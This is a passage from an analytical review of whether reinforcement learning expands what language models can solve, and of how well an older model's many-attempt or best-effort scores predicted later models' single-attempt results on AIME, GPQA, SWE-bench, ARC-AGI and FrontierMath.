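Across five models, average pass@256 on two years of the AIME and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. Counting each model's results separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. Their trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

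These gains are much larger than those of Chen and colleagues, but they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the teacher also supplied solutions from outside, as in the distillation that Yue and colleagues found to expand coverage. Cai and colleagues did not test the curriculum without the teacher, or the teacher without reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each is unknown.

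There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86. Although an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 was built for long reasoning, it scored only 15.2 percent on MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 49.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length or a strict format rule could explain the low score. If so, part of the gain from training may come from learning to finish answers properly.

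Zelikman and colleagues' work on addition is cleaner evidence that easier problems can open up harder ones, because no stronger model supplied solutions.

### Long training and partial credit

Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes such training. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

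To keep the model's answers varied, the researchers sampled at a high temperature, let unlikely words gain probability faster than usual, and penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and continued training.

In the ideal formula, training against a fixed reference multiplies the odds of a right answer by w and then stops. Resetting the reference lets training multiply the odds by w again. If w is 10, three stages multiply the odds by 1,000 and six stages by a million, enough to raise a success rate of one in a million to 50 percent. A k that fitted a short training run would then be far too small for a long one. A real run achieves these gains only if it samples enough right answers along the way.

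Partial credit can help a model learn from problems on which all its attempts fail. For programming, NVIDIA's researchers rewarded each attempt by the share of tests it passed, and they also gave partial credit on logic puzzles. Even when no program in a group is fully correct, one that passes seven tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes two. Training can then move towards a solution before the model has found one. Pass@k does not measure this progress because it counts only complete successes.

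Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains show that a long run need not stall as early as the runs of Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, which used only mathematics problems and far fewer of them. Because pass@1 measures single attempts, the gains alone don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with many attempts.

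### Learning to combine skills

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gave a model a new ability or strengthened one that it already had but rarely used after pretraining. Synthetic tasks such as Qu's help because researchers know which combinations the model has never seen and can generate as many test problems as they need. If a model fails all 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, its average success rate is below about 0.0012 percent at 95 percent confidence. This doesn't prove that the success rate is zero on every problem, but it makes later success much harder to explain as reweighting of answers the model could already produce.

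In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double each letter, so applying f and then g turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". Once the model could carry out single functions, they used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations. It then solved new combinations, including some with more functions than any it had trained on.

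Practice in combining functions also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's separate skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

They argue that earlier studies found little expansion because they tested tasks on which the base model already had a high pass@k. This objection is reasonable where coverage is near 100 percent, as on MATH500, but it doesn't explain why coverage fell on Omni-MATH, where the base model had not solved about 30 percent of the problems.

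*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used questions about invented people that involved two skills, recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. Combined questions required both. For example, one might ask for the job of the business partner of a company's new editor, where the prompt names the editor and the model must recall the other facts from training. Each question took two to five steps.

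The tests had three levels. The first used chains of relations that appeared in training, but with different people. The second joined relations from training into new chains. The third included at least one relation, such as "advisor", that did not appear in any training question. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on combined questions.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
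|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on separate skills | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture of separate and combined questions | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

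The model fine-tuned on about 181,000 combined questions did best on familiar chains and worst on new relations. The model that learned the skills separately reached 50.9 percent on new relations after reinforcement learning on only 12,800 combined questions. The same reinforcement learning helped much less when the model had learned only one of the two skills beforehand.

Cheng and colleagues also controlled for the starting score. They fine-tuned other models on a small number of combined questions until their pass@1 roughly matched that of the separate-skills model, then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning. The separate-skills model nearly doubled its accuracy while the others barely improved, so pass@1 before reinforcement learning did not predict the difference.

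Even with up to 512 attempts, the model that had learned separate skills stayed clearly behind the same model after reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned on combined questions matched its reinforcement-trained version within 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues' results similarly depended on what fine-tuning had already taught. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created a new way of combining the two skills. The evidence supports a real expansion in coverage, but a model that fails a question 512 times could still have a success rate of about 0.6 percent on it, and the separate-skills model could already answer about a quarter of the combined questions. Fine-tuning on a mixture of data also reached 43.3 percent on new relations, so reinforcement learning was not the only method that worked.

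The remaining mistakes suggest that reinforcement learning made the model better at joining the steps but can't supply facts the model doesn't know. Before reinforcement learning, 86 percent of the errors that Cheng and colleagues examined came from using facts in the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70 percent came from recalling facts learned in training, usually near the end.

### Why combining sometimes fails

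In Qu's models, good separate skills did not always combine. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Errors add up over a chain of steps, and a combined problem can also put the model in situations that never arose when it practised each skill alone. Even perfect accuracy on the separate skills therefore can't guarantee success on the combination.

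Experiments have given conflicting results on how much preparation a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of algebra problems. When the model was first fine-tuned on some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any examples of chains beforehand, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part. The paper notes that this result conflicts with those of Yuan and colleagues.

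The starting success rate may explain the difference. *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three parts, and a model that never completes one gets no reward. Qu's results fit this explanation, since nearly all the models with no successes before reinforcement learning still had none afterward.

Models also fail because they lack practice in combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on those skills, but they did not reliably improve on problems that needed two skills at once. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on single functions doesn't teach a model to combine them.

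*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, which fall between these synthetic tasks and ordinary mathematics. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the pattern A/B + C or a longer version of it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, it learned to use them, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model's rare successes on the removed kinds of puzzle would have been a poor predictor of what it could learn from training on the others.

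### When a preview is too low

The results on both sides can be true, because they mostly come from different conditions. Reinforcement learning tends to reweight existing solutions under these conditions:

- The base model already solves most of the problems within a few hundred attempts.
- The developer trains repeatedly on a small set of similar problems.
- Fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the combined task.
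- Only complete successes earn a reward, and the model rarely produces one on the hardest problems.

Reinforcement learning is more likely to make new problems solvable when the model has the separate skills but little practice in combining them, and when training rewards combinations simple enough for it to solve occasionally. Easier problems, partial credit or a teacher's solutions can provide a training signal when the hardest problems provide none. Long training helps if the problems are varied and the method keeps the model from settling on a few answers.

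Under those conditions, a forecast based on the base model's pass@k can be too low. The size of the error depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Most of the problems that Chen and colleagues' model newly solved had only one or two successes in 256 attempts, so they added almost nothing to pass@1. On OlympiadBench, their best method for preserving coverage reached a pass@1 of 37.1 percent, less than half the base model's pass@256. A forecaster who used that pass@256 to predict pass@1 would have guessed far too high and also missed some of the problems that training made solvable.

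For tasks built from a few reusable operations, the score itself can be too low, as it was for all of Qu's models that had some success beforehand. A forecaster who expects the next model to learn such a skill should test simpler combinations of the operations as well as the final task. If the current model sometimes succeeds on the simpler combinations, its having no successes on the hardest ones is weak evidence that the next model will also fail on them.

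## Successive models: did the old model's best effort match the new model's first attempt?

Commercial developers publish only some of their results, but occasionally a model's scores with one attempt and with much more effort are both public, and a later model's score on the same test comes out within months. These cases are the most direct evidence of how well a commercial model's best effort predicts a later model's first attempt.

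### Ten pairs of scores

Most of the usable pairs come from OpenAI, which published scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and o1 on the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Each model has a score for one attempt and for a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and scores out of 600 from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The old model in both cases is o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further in programming.

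For the successors, *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) gives o3's AIME score, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* gives o3's GPQA score, and *O3 mini* gives the score of the smaller o3-mini. The two o3 scores may not come from single attempts.

Two pairs come from other sources. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults that people had checked for suitability, and compared it with the best public system built on the same model. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* gives the score of the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

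The other pair is from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. IntuitionLabs reports GPT-5.2's ordinary score, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports the model's score when run inside software from the company Poetiq. GPT-5.4's score comes from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, an unofficial list.

| Test | Old model | Ordinary score | Best effort | Successor | Published |
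|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (vote of 64) | o1-preview: 44.6% | Both Sept 2024 |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (vote of 64) | o1: 74.4% | Both Sept 2024 |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (vote of 64), 93% (ranking of 1,000) | o3: 96.7%, o3-mini: 87.3% | 3 and 4 months apart |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% (vote of 64) | o1-preview: 73.3% | Both Sept 2024 |
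| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% (vote of 64) | o1: 77.3% | Both Sept 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% (vote of 64) | o3: 88% | 3 months apart |
| Codeforces rating | o1-ioi | 1807 | 2214 (tests and ranking) | o3: 2724 | Both in Feb 2025 paper |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 213 (50 submissions) | 362 (10,000 submissions) | o3: 396 (50 submissions) | 5 months apart |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% (best public system) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 62.3% | 2024 and Feb 2025 |
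| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 53–54% | 75% (Poetiq's software) | GPT-5.4: 73.3% | 3 months apart |

The successor clearly beat the old model's best effort in six rows and came within two points of it in three. In the remaining row, o1 on the AIME, the result depends on which model counts as the successor. o1's ranked score of 93 percent was higher than o3-mini's score and lower than o3's. Similarly, on Codeforces, o1-ioi's best effort was above o3-mini, which OpenAI rates at 2073, and far below o3.

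Forecasts based on the base model's pass@256 were instead too high, by more than 40 points on Omni-MATH. The difference is probably mainly because a majority vote ignores rare successes, which makes it a much more conservative predictor than pass@64. Voting also can't reproduce the gains from changing how a model works. It added 4 points to GPT-4o's AIME score, while training the model to reason at length added 35.

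The close match on GPQA between o1-preview's vote and o1's single attempt may come from a misprint. OpenAI's vote scores by subject fit a test with 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions. Weighting the subject scores by those counts reproduces OpenAI's overall GPQA scores for single attempts, but it gives 74.2 percent for o1-preview's vote, where OpenAI reports 78.3. The vote also predicted o1's single attempt less accurately within each subject than overall. It was 4.5 points too high in biology, 4.5 too low in chemistry and 3.3 too low in physics.

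The ARC-AGI-2 comparison is also inexact, because Poetiq's result does not come from the official private puzzles. The best effort also depends on who builds the system. IntuitionLabs lists other systems built around language models at 95.1 and 97.9 percent. A forecaster who used either score to predict GPT-5.4's would have been more than 20 points too high.

### Ten thousand submissions at the olympiad

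The IOI pair is the closest to a test of pass@k, because the contest's own tests score every submission and contestants keep their best result on each part of a problem. o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part. It also wrote random test inputs, and OpenAI's software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted 50 programs per problem. Those submissions scored 213 points. Fifty random submissions would have scored 156 on average, and 10,000 submissions scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Selection therefore gained only 57 of the 206 points that separated 50 random submissions from 10,000.

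Five months later, OpenAI reported 396 points for o3 with 50 submissions. This score also relied on more than a first attempt. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. But this selection rule is far simpler, and o3 did some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two outputs. OpenAI's engineers had built similar checks around o1-ioi by hand, so part of the extra effort outside the old model now happened within each of the new model's attempts.

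A successor's single attempt can therefore use much more computation than its predecessor's. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI (2025) reports a further tenfold increase in both training compute and the reasoning done while answering. It also says o3 does better than o1 at equal cost, so the additional reasoning doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Developers also keep using many attempts with the new models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that generates 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds and uses the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions to improve later ones. At the 2025 IOI it scored 439 points within 2,000 generations, enough for a gold medal, and 508 within 5,000. An evaluator who compares only models' best efforts will keep finding a gap between their performance in one attempt and in thousands.

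### Would a trend line have done as well?

The OpenAI scores allow a small test of whether previews beat a trend line. A simple trend forecast is that the next model will gain as many points as the last one did, up to a maximum score of 100. The table compares this forecast, in percent, with the old model's vote and a forecast of no change.

| Test and successor | Actual score | No change | Old model's vote | Last gain repeated |
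|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o1 | 74.4 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2024, o3 | 96.7 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | 77.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 96.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, o3 | 88 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| Average error (points) | | 16.7 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Both methods beat a forecast of no change, and the trend does slightly better than the vote. But in the second row a forecaster could have used o1's ranked score of 93 percent instead of its vote, which would have reduced the preview's average error to 8.1 points, slightly below the trend's. Because that choice reverses the result, four predictions about one company's models can't show which method is better.

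The choice of pairs is also a problem. OpenAI may have published o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions because that score was just above a medal threshold. Eight of the ten pairs come from the six months in which OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, when progress was unusually fast. With slower progress, the old models' best efforts would have been less likely to underestimate the new models' first attempts.

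When scores are near 100 percent, nearly any forecast looks accurate. On the 2025 AIME with a programming tool, o3 scored 98.4 percent with one attempt and 100 percent with a vote across eight attempts. Any successor that matched or beat o3's single-attempt score would therefore land within 1.6 points of the voted score.

### Apollo's forecast for software engineering

Apollo Research (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a more careful trend forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in February. The researchers first fitted a straight line to the best models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data from 38 models and six other benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points.

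Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54 percent with a simple agent and 87 percent with the best available system. The 54 percent forecast was much too low. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1 percent in April 2025, nine months early, without software built specially for the model. The conditions differed, because the forecasters stopped their agent after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, whereas OpenAI ran o3 at high reasoning effort. Nearly all the models used to make the forecast also predated long reasoning, and Apollo had warned that this might make it too conservative. The 87 percent forecast was somewhat too high, because the best published scores around January 2026 were near 80 percent.

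In this case, the old model's best result would have been a better forecast than the trend. The best system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 62.2 percent, which is closer to o3's score than the trend's 54 percent. The trend lines also projected that the best system would reach 90 percent around March 2026 and a simple agent would reach it in January 2028, 22 months later. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet system within months, though part of its advantage over the earlier 33 percent may come from a better agent.

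A trend line still gives a date with a range of uncertainty, which a preview does not. Apollo's 95 percent interval for when the best system would reach 90 percent ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Its interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Faults in SWE-bench Verified make both the forecast and the comparison of the two Claude models harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions.

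That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that made no mistakes would score about 84 percent, below Apollo's forecast of 87. In practice, a solution may pass a faulty test by matching a detail missing from the problem statement. An old model with many attempts has more chances to match it, and a newer model may have memorized it in training, so the newer model's first attempt could match the old model's best effort without any real improvement.

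Developers also run the benchmark differently. OpenAI tested o3 on only 477 of the problems for its April release. In its earlier paper on competitive programming, it gave each model five tries to produce a candidate fix. Differences of a point or two between companies therefore mean little, as does the near-perfect match in the Claude pair.

### How fast the price falls

Falling prices can also make a model's best-effort performance available for what one ordinary attempt costs today. If a best effort costs R times as much as an ordinary attempt, and the price of the same performance falls by a factor of f each year, this takes log R / log f years.

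Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) very roughly estimates f at 5 to 10. In its main example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. The table gives the wait in years.

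| Cost of the best effort | Price falls 5 times a year | Price falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary attempts | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 ordinary attempts | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 64 ordinary attempts | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 ordinary attempts | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The new models in the pairs above caught up in much less than two years. o3 beat a vote over 64 of o1's attempts within about three months. One reason is that the new model may use more compute in its single attempt. Another is that repeated sampling is a very inefficient way to raise a score, so even a moderately better model can make most of the extra compute unnecessary.

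The most expensive example is an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7 percent with 6 attempts and $26 per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts and $4,560 per puzzle. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra money went to making more of them. Commenters in the forum discussion *o3* repeated a rumour that the system submitted its most frequent answer. If so, the additional 12 points came from puzzles where the model's most common answer was right but six attempts were too few to identify it.

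A year later, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* used the price of that run to show how much more efficient GPT-5.2 was. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. That price is nearly 9,000 times lower than the price of the 1,024-attempt run 14 months earlier. If prices fell tenfold each year, a drop that large would take almost four years. Gemini also scored 22 points higher than the six-attempt run, at one-fiftieth of the price.

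The comparison exaggerates the general rate of progress. ARC Prize estimated the early o3's costs from the later prices of o3-pro, and OpenAI never released the version that ARC Prize tested. OpenAI had trained that version on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and developers of later models had another year to prepare for similar puzzles. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models that learned from larger ones, because such models tend to be less reliable on other tasks. It adds that models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well they are trained.

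### Ord's less optimistic reading

The philosopher Toby Ord expects extra test-time compute to remain expensive. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slopes of o1's training and test-time curves. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute.

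He finds the same ratio between models. By his estimate, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Each new model's gain was therefore equivalent to only a threefold increase in the previous model's reasoning, which suggests that running a model with far more compute than that previews models several releases later.

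Two threefold savings in tokens between OpenAI's introduction of o1 in September 2024 and GPT-5's release in August 2025 make a ninefold saving in 11 months. This is close to the upper end of Epoch AI's range for prices, so the two accounts mostly agree about the recent past but disagree about whether the trend will continue. Ord argues that reinforcement learning could be increased with little extra compute only because it started from almost nothing. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. The paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. If Ord is right, new models will take longer to match in one attempt what older models achieve with extra test-time compute.

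Epoch AI replies that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also cites an experiment in which an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Better methods could therefore produce further gains with less extra compute, although that experiment was far smaller than the training of o1 or o3.

Ord's other argument, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), is about the price of the newest results. Ord used a chart from METR to work out what models cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours. Ord calls this moderate evidence and suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models are several times too high.

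Costs at the frontier can rise even as the cost of any fixed task falls. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. A new model may do its predecessor's hardest task cheaply and still need an expensive run for the longest task it can manage. A forecaster who wants to know when a costly result will become routine should therefore track the cost of that task, not the cost of tasks at the limit of the newest model's ability.

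## FrontierMath: a prediction that can be checked

Most comparisons of an old model's best effort with a new model's first attempt were made by people who already knew both scores. For the FrontierMath benchmark, the estimate came before the new model's score. In an October 2025 article for Epoch AI, Burnham estimated how much of the benchmark the models then available could solve with unlimited attempts, and proposed a way to check the prediction once a better model arrived.

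FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, with 350 in the version used at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate mathematics to problems for advanced graduate students, and that Tier 4 is research mathematics. Epoch AI kept 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4 private for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that a model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Software then compares the answer with a key, so a model gets no credit for good reasoning if its answer doesn't match.

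### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, with a limit of a million tokens per problem. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search. OpenAI carried out those 16 runs, and Epoch AI graded them.

| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
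| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | not run | |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the one before. If that continued, going from 32 to 64 runs would add half a point to GPT-5's total and further runs would add nothing, so Burnham guessed that the total would level off below 50 percent. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT Agent would gain about 6 more points.

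These limits assume that the gains shrink by a constant amount with each doubling, but they could instead shrink by a constant fraction. GPT-5's gains fell by roughly a quarter with each doubling, which would still put its limit near 50 percent. ChatGPT Agent's gains fell by only about a sixth, which would raise its limit from 55 percent to almost 70. Four or five gains are too few to tell the two patterns apart. Burnham acknowledged that the curve might also keep rising very slowly without a limit.

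As a check, he drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that 100 more attempts at each of the 125 problems would solve a large share of them, but they could still solve a moderate number. If they could solve 31, a random sample of ten would include none of those 31 about 5 percent of the time. Solving those 31 would add nearly 11 points to the score.

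### Pooling every run

Burnham also counted every problem that any model had solved in any run Epoch AI had on file, which he called "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Across those 127 runs, models had solved 165 problems, or 57 percent of the set.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
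| Epoch AI's regular tests of various models | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Of the 165 problems, 140 had been solved by at least two sources, so models from different companies mostly succeeded on the same ones. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, probably because some problems require obscure results that a model can look up. A pool therefore depends on the tools as well as the models in it, and it has no single k that a forecaster could reuse for another pair of models.

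To estimate the pool's limit, Burnham added the 7 points he expected from more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, then another 6 for all the other models, which gave 70 percent. He considered this figure generous because it assumed that none of the gains would overlap. He set aside another 10 percent for faulty problems and concluded that current models probably couldn't solve the remaining 20 percent.

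Burnham did not say which model would match the 57 percent, or when. Epoch AI had separately projected from past scores that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026, and Burnham noted that a model that reliably solved the problems in the pool would be most of the way there. When a model reached 70 percent, he wanted to count how many of the problems it solved were already in the pool. If all of them were, the model would only be more reliable than its predecessors, but if it also solved many other problems, it could do mathematics that they could not.

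### Later scores on Tiers 1–3

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is between GPT-5's 46 percent with 32 runs and the pool's 57 percent, and one point above ChatGPT Agent's score with 16 runs. These earlier scores were a good rough forecast of the level the best model would reach within five months.

The prediction worked less well for the models in between. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38 percent in Epoch AI's test, about what GPT-5 achieves in three or four runs. OpenAI reported 40.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about what GPT-5 achieves in five. Using GPT-5's 32-run score as the forecast would have overestimated GPT-5.2 Thinking by about 6 points and underestimated GPT-5.4 Pro by about 4.

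The conditions also differed. A software fault made Burnham's 32 runs use GPT-5's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one he intended, although the two settings had scored only two points apart in single runs. The "Pro" models use much more computation per answer than the ordinary versions. GPT-5 had no web search in the 32 runs, while GPT-5.4 Pro apparently used a published paper to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. ChatGPT Agent may therefore be the fairer comparison.

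OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, along with solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of those 237 and 42 percent of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld, a difference that could be due to chance. On Tier 4, it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, solving 55 percent of them compared with 25 percent of the others, so leaked solutions probably don't explain the higher scores.

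The 50 percent score doesn't show which problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved. It solved about 145 of the 290, and the pool contained 165, so the two sets could share anywhere from 20 to 145 problems. Only the count Burnham proposed could show whether the preview identified the right problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its publications on the subject, includes no such count for Tiers 1–3.

### The hardest problems

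Epoch AI published most of the data that the count requires for Tier 4, and the October results were a poor preview of what a later model solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported in October 2025 that models had solved 9 of the 48 private problems across all runs to date. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in its March run, so at least half of the problems it solved were not among those 9.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in January GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems then in the pool and 4 outside it.

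| Model and date | Pool before its run | Solved in one run | New to all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Row by row, the pool predicted the next score quite well, but by then it included close relatives of the model being tested. For example, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had already solved one of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro went on to solve. A forecast based only on the October pool of 9 would have been 6 problems too low in January and 9 too low in March. Under Burnham's chain-of-steps model, errors should be larger here than on Tiers 1–3, because Tier 4 solutions probably take more steps.

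Some of the new solutions used methods that the problem writers had not intended. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, GPT-5.4 Pro found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI also reported that models had solved two of Jay Pantone's problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Other successes were harder to attribute to shortcuts. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which it also solved.

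Extra attempts could partly make up for using a less expensive version of a current model. Epoch AI ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4 at its highest reasoning setting. At least one of the ten runs solved 38 percent of the problems, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. One run also solved a problem that no model had solved before, which raised the number of Tier 4 problems solved by at least one model to 20.

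### Right answers marked wrong

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. The total is 147 of 350 problems, or 42 percent. Burnham had allowed for an error rate of 10 percent, more than Epoch AI's original estimate of 7 percent.

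Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter by the commentator abvx, reports that many were lost signs, off-by-one answers, or mistakes in turning a correct solution into checking code, but gives no counts. Epoch AI had found a few such cases earlier. On one Tier 4 problem, faulty grading software had rejected correct answers from five models, including GPT-5 Pro. On a public sample problem, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

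When the key rejects the right answer, a model that solves the problem on every attempt has a measured success rate of zero, and more attempts don't help. Suppose a share e of the problems have such keys, and S(k) is the model's pass@k on the others. Then

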